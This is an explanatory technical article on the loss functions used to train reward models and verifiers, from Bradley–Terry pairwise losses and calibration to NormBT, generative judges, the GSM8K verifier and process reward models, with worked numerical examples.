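# Loss functions for training scoring models on labelled preference and classification data

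## Scoring models, labels and losses

A scoring model is a machine-learning model that takes a pair of texts, usually a prompt x and a response y, and returns one real number r(x, y), which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use this score as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that makes highly scored responses more likely. After training, they can use the score to pick one answer out of several. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scoring models, also lists filtering training data as a use. A scoring model used in these ways is called a reward model. A verifier is a scoring model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, mostly in mathematics and programming.

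The meaning of a model's score depends on how the model was trained. Engineers collect labelled responses, choose a loss function (a formula for how badly the scores fit the labels) and adjust the model until the loss is low. Some losses apply to single responses and others to pairs. The choice of loss determines whether a score of 1.3 means anything by itself.

### From language model to scoring model

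Scoring models of this kind usually start as language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides a language model into two parts. The backbone, a large neural network, turns the sequence into a list of numbers called the hidden representation. The unembedding matrix turns that list into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

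To build a scoring model, engineers keep the backbone and remove the unembedding matrix. In its place they put a layer with a single output, the scalar head. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, uses the common form:

r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

Here h_last is the hidden representation at the last token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The head starts from random weights and the backbone starts from the language model's weights. *CRISP* trains both. The output is unbounded, so a score can be −7 or 40.

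In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) apply the idea to multiple-choice questions. They join the question and one candidate answer into a single sequence, compute its score, and do the same for each of the other candidates. They leave out the constant b, which has no effect here because they only compare candidates for the same question, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the comparisons. The constant matters when judging whether a single answer is good enough on its own. In Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion parameters, the hidden representation has 1,024 entries, so a head without b adds only 1,024 parameters.

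The score comes from the last token because these language models use causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Only the representation at the end can therefore depend on the whole prompt and response. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives this as the reason why no separate averaging over tokens is necessary. *BaseReward* (2025) uses a small two-layer network as its head, and some verifiers return a number after every token, but these differences hardly matter for the losses, which only require a number.

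### What the labels contain

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" The response "102" gets the label true, or 1, and the response "112" gets the label false, or 0. This kind of label applies to a single response and doesn't require comparing it with another.

Many requests have no correct answer. If a user asks for a short apology to a customer, an annotator can read two drafts and mark the second as better. The two drafts and the mark form a preference pair. The annotator hasn't said whether either draft is good, since both may be excellent or both unusable.

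The annotator could also rate each draft on a scale from 1 to 5. Like a true-or-false label, a rating applies to one response, but it has more than two possible values. It also relies on the annotator to apply the same standard for a 4 across prompts and over time.

Some of these labels can be converted into others. A draft rated 5 and a draft rated 2 make a preference pair. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common practice with graded data. The conversion discards the size of the difference, so 5 against 2 becomes the same label as 3 against 2. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem also make a pair. Neither ratings nor correctness can be recovered from a label that records only which response was preferred.

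Preference pairs can also rank answers that are equally good. Malik and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. True-or-false labels mark both as correct, but an annotator who has to choose between them ranks one higher arbitrarily, and a model can learn that arbitrary preference.

### Losses, the sigmoid and cross-entropy

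The loss on a labelled example is near zero when the model's output fits the label and grows as the output gets further from it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all examples. The obvious choice for ratings is the regression loss, which is the squared difference between score and rating. For example, a score of 3.2 for a response rated 4 has a loss of 0.8², or 0.64.

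The standard way to lower a loss is gradient descent. For every parameter, the training program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process on further examples. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compare this to a hiker in a canyon who always takes the steepest way down. They note that gradient descent is sure to reach the lowest loss with logistic regression, a simple classifier that has one weight per input feature, but may get stuck at a higher loss with a neural network of many layers. Two losses with the same ideal solution can therefore produce different trained models.

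A yes-or-no label calls for a probability, and a raw score can be any number at all. The sigmoid function makes the conversion:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ maps a score of 0 to 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88, and a score of −2 to 0.12. The last two outputs add up to 1 because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z) for every z. The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Passing a score through a sigmoid therefore treats the score as log odds, so a score of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. By extension, engineers also call the raw score a logit.

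Cross-entropy follows from this in a few lines. Write p = σ(r) for the model's probability that the label is positive, and t for the actual label, 1 or 0. The model assigns probability p to a positive label and 1 − p to a negative one, and a single expression covers both cases:

p^t · (1 − p)^(1 − t)

If the labels are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms. That product is the likelihood, and the method of maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best parameters where they were. Changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. For one example the result is

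−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

and this is the binary cross-entropy. It is the negative log-likelihood of a yes-or-no label, so minimising it amounts to looking for the model under which the observed labels were most probable. In terms of the score, a positive label costs −log σ(r) and a negative label costs −log σ(−r). This is the pointwise logistic loss, the one that verifiers apply to solutions.

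In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36. If it is negative, the loss is −log 0.30, about 1.2. The loss has no upper limit, and reaches 4.6 when a positive review is given a 0.01 probability of being positive. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − t, the predicted probability minus the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative). If the review is positive, the slope is −0.3, and a training step raises the score a little. If it is negative, the slope is +0.7, and the step lowers the score by more than twice as much. As the prediction approaches the label, the slope approaches zero and the steps get smaller.

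For a preference pair, the same formula uses the difference between the two scores instead of a single score. This gives the pairwise logistic loss, −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

### Order, threshold and probability

The least demanding requirement for a score is that it put responses in the right order, and best-of-N sampling needs nothing more. A language model produces N responses y₁, …, y_N to the same prompt x, and the system returns the one to which the scoring model gives the highest score r(x, yᵢ). Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that only relative order matters here. Doubling every score, adding ten to it or passing it through a sigmoid does not change which response is chosen. *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (2026) similarly treats any increasing function of the probability of a positive label as a correct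 solution to the statistical problem of ranking positive examples above negative ones.

Ranking error is the share of positive–negative pairs, or better–worse pairs, that a model's scores put in the wrong order. Suppose two correct solutions score 2.0 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 1.0 and −1.0. Of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong solution, only one is out of order (0.5 against 1.0), so the ranking error is 1/4. For yes-or-no labels, many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) describes AUC as the fraction of pairs in which the positive example has the higher score, with ties counting half. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) states that ranking error is one minus AUC, so the AUC in this example is 0.75.

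Best-of-N depends only on how a model ranks responses to the same prompt, while an AUC over a whole dataset also includes pairs that match a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave their order unchanged but could change the dataset's AUC considerably. A model can therefore be excellent at choosing among answers to each question but poor at telling which questions got good answers.

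A usable threshold requires more than a ranking of responses. Best-of-N always returns something, so when all N responses are bad, it can only pick the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace this problem to the labels, because comparisons between responses don't show which ones are acceptable. They let annotators reject all the candidates and fix the score of that rejection at zero. A score above zero then means that the response is better than no response. The standard may differ from prompt to prompt, since people tolerate less in a factual answer than in a poem. If no response scores above zero, a system can decline to answer or pass the request to a human. It can also stop sampling as soon as one does.

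The most demanding use treats the score, after the sigmoid, as a literal probability. This requires calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, explains that about 70% of the cases to which a model gives a 70% chance should turn out positive. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the observed share of positives in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. A bin with a mean prediction of 0.85 and 65% positives has a difference of 0.20.

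Calibrated probabilities can inform decisions that an ordering alone cannot, such as how many samples to draw, which is how Park and colleagues use them. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, give a chance of at least C that one or more are correct. For a 95% chance, this means 5 attempts when p is 0.5 and 29 when p is 0.1. If a model estimates p as 0.5 when it is actually 0.1, sampling would stop after 5 attempts, with only about a 41% chance of a correct answer.

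Cross-entropy favours calibration because predicting the true probability minimises the average loss. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, Roitman computes an average loss of 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.76 for an overconfident 0.9, and 0.69 for a cautious 0.5. The squared error of a probability has the same property. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the pointwise logistic loss would therefore drive each score towards the logit of the true probability that the response is positive. Real models have limited data and flexibility, so their calibration needs checking.

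A model can have good calibration without good ranking, or the reverse. If 60% of all emails are spam, a model that assigns 0.6 to every email is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank any email above another. Squaring a set of calibrated probabilities preserves their order but leaves them miscalibrated, since 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. If the scores are comparable across prompts, an engineer can often correct such a distortion afterwards by using yes-or-no labels to fit an increasing curve from scores to observed frequencies.

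The pointwise logistic loss, which is computed on single responses, depends on the score itself and so fixes where zero lies. The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so zero can shift from one prompt to the next. Whether the two losses produce the same ranking of responses is much less obvious, and best-of-N depends only on that ranking.

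## Reward models for summaries and instructions: learning from ranked pairs

The pairwise logistic loss follows from an assumed model of how people choose between two texts. In this model, each response to a prompt has a hidden utility r, which an annotator perceives with random error ε. The annotator picks the response with the larger r + ε, so the winner w and the loser l satisfy r_w + ε_w > r_l + ε_l. The same annotator might choose differently on another day, most likely when the two utilities are close.

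### From noisy choices to a loss

The probability of each choice depends on how the errors are distributed. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest of many random values, leads to a very simple answer. A Gumbel error falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)). Write d = r_w − r_l for the gap between the utilities. Response w wins if ε_l is smaller than ε_w + d, and averaging over all values z of ε_w gives

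P(w beats l) = ∫ exp(−e^(−(z + d))) · e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)) dz

Substituting t = e^(−z) turns this into the integral of e^(−t(1 + e^(−d))) over t from 0 to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Lambert starts from its older form, in which every item has a positive strength p and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting p = e^r gives the sigmoid again.

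The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a model with Gaussian errors in 1927. The difference between two Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the probability that the stronger response wins is Φ(d/s), where d is the gap in scores, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s sets the scale. If s is chosen so that the two models' curves are equally steep at zero, they nearly match for small gaps, and both give about 0.69 at a gap of 0.8. They differ more at large gaps. At a gap of 5, the weaker response wins 0.7% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.09% under Thurstone. If an annotator picks the weaker response by mistake, the negative log-likelihood is about 5 under Bradley–Terry and 7 under Thurstone. At a gap of 10, the figures are 10 and 22. Labelling mistakes at large gaps therefore affect training much more under Thurstone's model.

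Nobody observes the utilities, so engineers let a scoring model r(x, y) stand in for them and choose its parameters by maximum likelihood. As with yes-or-no labels, the negative log-likelihood of independent comparisons is a sum, and each pair contributes the term

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

or, in an equivalent form that Lambert also gives, log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)). This is logistic regression on score differences. With a linear head of weights w, the constant b cancels and the difference is w · (h_w − h_l).

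Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of the same post, giving 1.2 to the one the annotator preferred and 0.4 to the other. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371. If the annotator had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.171.

Adding 5 to scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The added amount can differ between prompts, such as 5 for one and −40 for the next, as long as it is the same for all responses to the same prompt. A score of 6.2 by itself therefore doesn't mean that a summary is good.

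Multiplying the scores does change the loss. Doubling them widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability to 0.83. If annotators prefer the first summary 69% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.62 to 0.68. The gap between two scores is therefore meaningful as the log odds of a preference, although the individual scores have no meaning on their own.

### From four-way choices to ranked lists

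Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) were early users of this loss with deep networks, which they trained on video rather than text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and used the sum of a network's predicted rewards over each clip as that clip's score. They compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

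In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their annotators read a prompt and picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The team had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

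The Gumbel assumption also covers a choice among four options. If each utility has its own independent Gumbel error, option b has the highest utility with probability e^(r_b) / Σ e^(r_i), with the sum over all four options. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and with only two options it reduces to the pairwise loss. If the scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5 and the annotator picks the first option, its probability is 0.52 and the loss is 0.66, compared with 1.39 for a model that scores all four equally. The label doesn't record the order of the other three options.

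Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 such choices to train a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, both for summaries and for positive sentiment. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 46% for summaries and 38% for sentiment, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

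A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced the four-way choice with pairs. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their closely trained annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They trained the reward model with the pairwise logistic loss. Doubling the training data raised the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

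The model also learned a bias towards length from the comparisons. When annotators had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Nothing in the loss prevents this. If longer summaries win more often in the training data, a model that rewards length will fit the data better.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

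These pairs overlap heavily, because every response in a list of nine appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, a single pass could use the same response in eight separate updates. This had much the same effect as repeating the data eight times, and the reward model overfitted before the pass ended. The team therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, as a single batch element. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. Training also took less compute, because the network could process each response once and reuse its score in every pair.

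The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

−1 / (K(K − 1)/2) · Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

Without the division, a list of nine would weigh six times as much as a list of four.

The Plackett–Luce model is an alternative to averaging over pairs. It repeats the choice that Ziegler and colleagues used, multiplying the probability that the top response is the best of all K by the probability that the second is the best of those remaining, and so on down the list. With independent Gumbel errors, this product is the exact probability of the whole ranking. The average over pairs is an approximation, because it treats the pairs as independent evidence. Four responses form six pairs, which could turn out in 64 ways if they were independent, though the responses have only 24 possible orders. But each pair taken alone still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so with enough data both losses lead to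 the same scores.

All three OpenAI teams had to choose a zero point because the loss doesn't determine one. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the original model's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with responses its annotators wrote. Such a shift sets the average score, but it moves all scores by the same amount, so it can't make scores for different prompts comparable.

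The loss has hardly changed since. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used it to train the reward model for a family of Nvidia reasoning models. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and made one pass over 82,000 preference pairs in batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.000002. Longer training gave worse results, as it had with InstructGPT. Most of their gains came from using larger models. On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher, accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. They warn that the reward model with the best RewardBench score didn't always produce the best language model.

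Wang and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that suits the pairwise loss well. For each prompt, it samples several responses, subtracts their mean score from each score, and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any constant the reward model adds to every score for that prompt, so the scores don't need a fixed zero point. The lack of one mattered only when Wang and colleagues wanted to penalise responses that mixed languages. Because the scores had no fixed lower limit, the researchers gave such a response the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

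### What a training step changes

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(d) − 1. If p = σ(d) is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, a training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, each in proportion to 1 − p. This quantity is 0.31 in the example with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and would be 0.69 if the scores were swapped. It approaches 1 for pairs that the model puts in the wrong order with a large gap, and falls to 0.02 for a pair that it orders correctly with a gap of 4.

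The slope of the loss never reaches zero, which helps explain the overfitting. Most pairs have a single label, and a large network can learn to order nearly all of them correctly. It can then reduce the loss further by widening the score gap in every pair, including pairs on which annotators would split 60 to 40. Stopping after one pass over the data limits this.

The scores aren't free to move by themselves, though. A training step changes the parameters, and the chain rule gives their gradient as

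−(1 − p) · (∇r_w − ∇r_l)

where ∇r is the gradient of a score with respect to the parameters. For the weights w of a linear head, ∇r is just the hidden representation h. The gradient for the head is therefore −(1 − p)(h_w − h_l), and its length is (1 − p) times the distance between the two representations.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that this second factor distorts training. Suppose the model gets two pairs equally wrong, with 1 − p = 0.69. In one pair, a refusal beats a harmful answer, and the representations are 20 units apart. In the other, correct code beats the same code with one faulty line, and the representations are 2 units apart. The head's gradient has length 13.8 for the first pair and 1.38 for the second. A step along the gradient changes the gap between a pair's scores in proportion to the squared distance, so the first gap changes a hundred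 times as much as the second.

For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound on the size of the gradient. They assume that two responses with similar representations also respond similarly to changes in the network's parameters. Under that assumption, a small distance between representations guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the distance is large. In their measurements, gradients grew steadily with distance among pairs with almost the same prediction error. RewardBench's Reasoning category, which includes many pairs of nearly identical solutions, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

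NormBT multiplies the loss on each pair by μ / ‖h_w − h_l‖, where ‖h_w − h_l‖ is the distance between the representations of the preferred and rejected responses, and μ is a running average of that distance over recent batches. Close pairs get more weight and distant pairs less, while the average weight stays near 1. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by moving representations apart. The weight for a given pair doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. A perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would therefore end up with the same preference probabilities without the weighting, so any benefit comes from how it changes the course of training.

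Xie and colleagues tested this with two base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Across the four combinations, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and accuracy in its Reasoning category rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. The other categories changed little on average, with some losses, such as a fall in Chat from 86.0% to 83.8% in one setting. In best-of-N tests with up to 402 responses per prompt, the models trained with NormBT also picked responses that a larger reward model scored higher.

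The gains on close pairs fit the explanation, but other results suggest that the method is delicate despite its simple formula. Without the running average, the 2-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy was 67.8%, below the 72.3% it reached with the ordinary loss. Gradient clipping alone, a standard technique that caps the length of each update, achieved almost half of the improvement on Reasoning. The models were also small by the standards of Nemotron-Cascade, and a larger network may separate correct from faulty code more clearly even without the method.

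### Ties, cycles and disagreement

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits of the Bradley–Terry model. The model does not allow for ties, assumes preferences are transitive, and reduces all aspects of quality to one number. The guide gives no data on how much these limits matter, but the OpenAI projects and their successors had to deal with each of them.

Ties are the easiest to handle. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good and then split the label, counting half a win for each side. The loss becomes

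−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. The developers of *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, treated ties in the same way. The InstructGPT team encouraged its annotators to mark ties but dropped them before training, and Wang and colleagues removed about 4,000 near-ties from one of their sources.

Dropping ties discards useful evidence. If annotators find two answers equally good but the model scores them two points apart, training on a split label pulls the scores together, and dropping the pair leaves the error uncorrected. However, a split label can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equal from two that divide people evenly. Xie and colleagues' tests suggest that reward models do have trouble with equally good answers. On the part of RewardBench 2 that covers questions with several such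 answers, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 11.2 out of 100 with the ordinary loss and 14.8 with NormBT. But this small model did poorly on most of the benchmark, so the loss is only one possible cause of its low scores.

Giving each response a single score assumes more than transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the scores determine both that A beats C and how often, because the log odds add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. Real preferences can break this rule or even form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, each time by 70 to 30. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so they predict 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

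The way teams collect data can hide such circles. An annotator who ranks nine responses in one list can't produce a circle, so the 36 pairs from that list will be transitive whether or not the annotator would have chosen consistently in 36 separate comparisons.

The assumption that all annotators share a single scale probably matters most. The derivation treats disagreement as random error around a shared utility. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer the long one just as firmly, the pooled data favour the short answer 58% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is 0.32. The model then predicts a weak preference, although every annotator has a strong one. The pooled comparisons alone can't distinguish this split from a weak preference shared by all annotators.

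InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect both errors and real differences in preference. The team tested how well the scores predicted other people's preferences by dividing its annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unseen group and 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. The drop is small, but all the annotators came from a pool of about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scores would fit the public's preferences.

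Christiano and colleagues also questioned the error distribution. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but a tired annotator can press the wrong button on even the easiest pair. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(d) + 0.05. This caps predictions at 95% and the loss from a single wrong label at −log 0.05, or about 3. The text-based systems that followed went back to the plain sigmoid.

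### Other functions of the gap

Other functions besides the sigmoid can reward a positive gap. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained the same 27-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 preference pairs with eight losses and compared the results on RewardBench. In the table, d is the gap r_w − r_l, and m, γ, T and t are settings the engineer chooses.

| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
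|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| With temperature | −log σ(d/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(d))^γ · log σ(d) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2·max(σ(d) − 0.5, 0))^γ · log σ(d) | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(d)^(1 − t)) / (1 − t), t < 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
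| Margin squared error | (d − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_w) − log(1 − σ(r_l)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry loss is the best overall, but the top scores are too close to support a ranking. When they removed training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the model, its average rose from 93.8 to 94.3. This modest change in the data moved the score by as much as the difference between Bradley–Terry and hinge. The focal loss also scored slightly higher than Bradley–Terry on Chat Hard and Reasoning, and its average was lower only because of Chat.

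Some of the near-equalities follow from the formulas. Dividing the gap by a temperature T only changes the units, because a model can multiply all its scores by T and get the same loss, so any difference in results must come from how training proceeds. The focal loss puts less weight on pairs that the model already orders confidently. It changes the prediction-error factor in the gradient, while NormBT changes the distance factor. With the focal loss, σ(d) no longer estimates the true probability of a preference, but this doesn't affect results on a benchmark that checks only the order.

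The hinge loss is zero for a pair whose gap exceeds m. Margin squared error also penalises gaps larger than m, so it pulls overwhelming and narrow wins towards the same gap. That may be why it had the lowest Chat score of the losses that depend only on the gap, although its Reasoning score was the highest in the table.

Cross-entropy is the only loss in the table that depends on more than the gap. It treats every winner as a positive example and every loser as a negative one, which pushes all winners above zero and all losers below it, whatever the prompt. But a losing answer to an easy question may be better than a winning answer to a hard one. Cross-entropy's accuracy on Chat was 74.9%, about 15 points below the next-worst loss, while its accuracy on Safety was the highest, at 94.0%. In many of the safety pairs in the training data, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies.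 The winner is acceptable and the loser isn't, so a fixed zero point makes sense for these pairs.

Engineers are still adjusting the basic formula. *AdaJudge* (2026), for example, combines a temperature with a focal term and gives more weight to pairs where annotators expressed a stronger preference.

### Judges that reason before scoring

All of these losses require a scoring model that gives the same response the same score every time. Some newer judges are language models that write out their reasoning about a response before rating it, so the rating depends on the reasoning they happened to write. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, study a judge that ends by answering whether the response is good. The probability of "Yes" replaces the strength p in the older form of the Bradley–Terry model. Since preference data don't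 include the judge's reasoning, the strength of a response has to be its average probability of "Yes" over all the reasoning the judge might write. If q_w and q_l are these averages for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is −log(q_w / (q_w + q_l)).

Averaging the ordinary loss over samples of reasoning doesn't give this loss, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Suppose two equally likely lines of reasoning lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithm of the average probability, 0.5, is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. The gradient also needs an extra term, because training changes both which reasoning the judge writes and how it rates the response afterwards.

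Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient by sampling four pieces of reasoning per response and weighting each by its share of the total probability of "Yes". They multiply the whole update by q_l / (q_w + q_l), which is the factor 1 − p from the ordinary gradient. Compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model, their method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.2% to 70.5% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 58.7% to 61.4% on instruction following, and from 77.2% to 81.6% on mathematics. When they left out the factor 1 − p, accuracy on mathematics fell to 62.1%.

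## Verifiers for mathematics and code: learning from right and wrong answers

In much of mathematics and programming, a script can label solutions, so annotators don't need to compare them. The script can check a solution's final answer against the known one, or run a program on unit tests, which compare its output with the expected output for given inputs. Each solution gets its own label, correct or incorrect, and engineers can train a verifier directly on these labels.

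### Fixing the zero point

Suppose a verifier gives 1.2 to a correct solution and 0.4 to an incorrect one. The pointwise logistic loss is −log σ(1.2) = 0.263 for the first and −log σ(−0.4) = 0.913 for the second, or 1.176 in total. The incorrect solution has the higher loss because its score of 0.4 means a predicted 60% chance of being correct. Adding 5 to both scores raises that chance to 99.6% and the total loss to 5.41, nearly all of it from the incorrect solution. The pairwise logistic loss stays at 0.371. Subtracting 0.8 from the original scores gives 0.4 and −0.4, with a total pointwise loss of 1.026, the lowest that any common shift can reach.

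Some verifiers instead minimise the squared error (σ(r) − t)², where t is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Squared error also fixes the zero point of the scores, since the total in the example rises from 0.41 to 0.99 when both scores go up by 5. But its slope with respect to the score is 2(σ(r) − t) · σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), compared with σ(r) − t for the logistic loss. For an incorrect solution with a score of 5.4, the slope is 0.009 for squared error and 0.996 for the logistic loss. Squared error therefore barely corrects a verifier that is confidently wrong, but the small slope also limits the damage when the label is wrong instead.

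### The GSM8K verifier

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an influential early verifier at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used 7,500 of them for training. They first trained a language model, the generator, for two passes over the written solutions, because longer training made its samples less varied. The generator then produced 100 solutions to each training problem, and a script marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. The team trained the verifier for one pass over the resulting 750,000 or so labelled solutions.

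The team used squared error and found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. They reserved one token in the vocabulary for the verdict and learned a scale and a shift for its raw score, rather than replacing the unembedding matrix with a scalar head. This kept the verifier's ability to predict text, so it could train on ordinary solutions at the same time, which improved its judgments.

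By default, the verifier made a prediction after every token, with the final outcome as the label. Partway through a solution, the best prediction is the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from there. This is harder than judging a finished solution, and training started more slowly, but the token-level verifier eventually did better than a version that made a single prediction at the end, which soon overfitted. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, closed most of the gap between the two.

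At test time, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. With a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each, it slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. More samples helped only up to 400 per problem, after which accuracy fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear as more solutions are sampled.

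### Labels for each step

A solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and when the answer is wrong, checking it doesn't locate the mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Researchers call a verifier trained on such labels a process reward model, and one trained on final answers an outcome reward model.

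The process model predicts a label token after each step, and training maximises the log-likelihood of the correct token, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy over the steps. The score of a solution is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake, so each prediction is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. Multiplying these probabilities therefore gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. A solution with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.95, scores only 0.60. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the same product.

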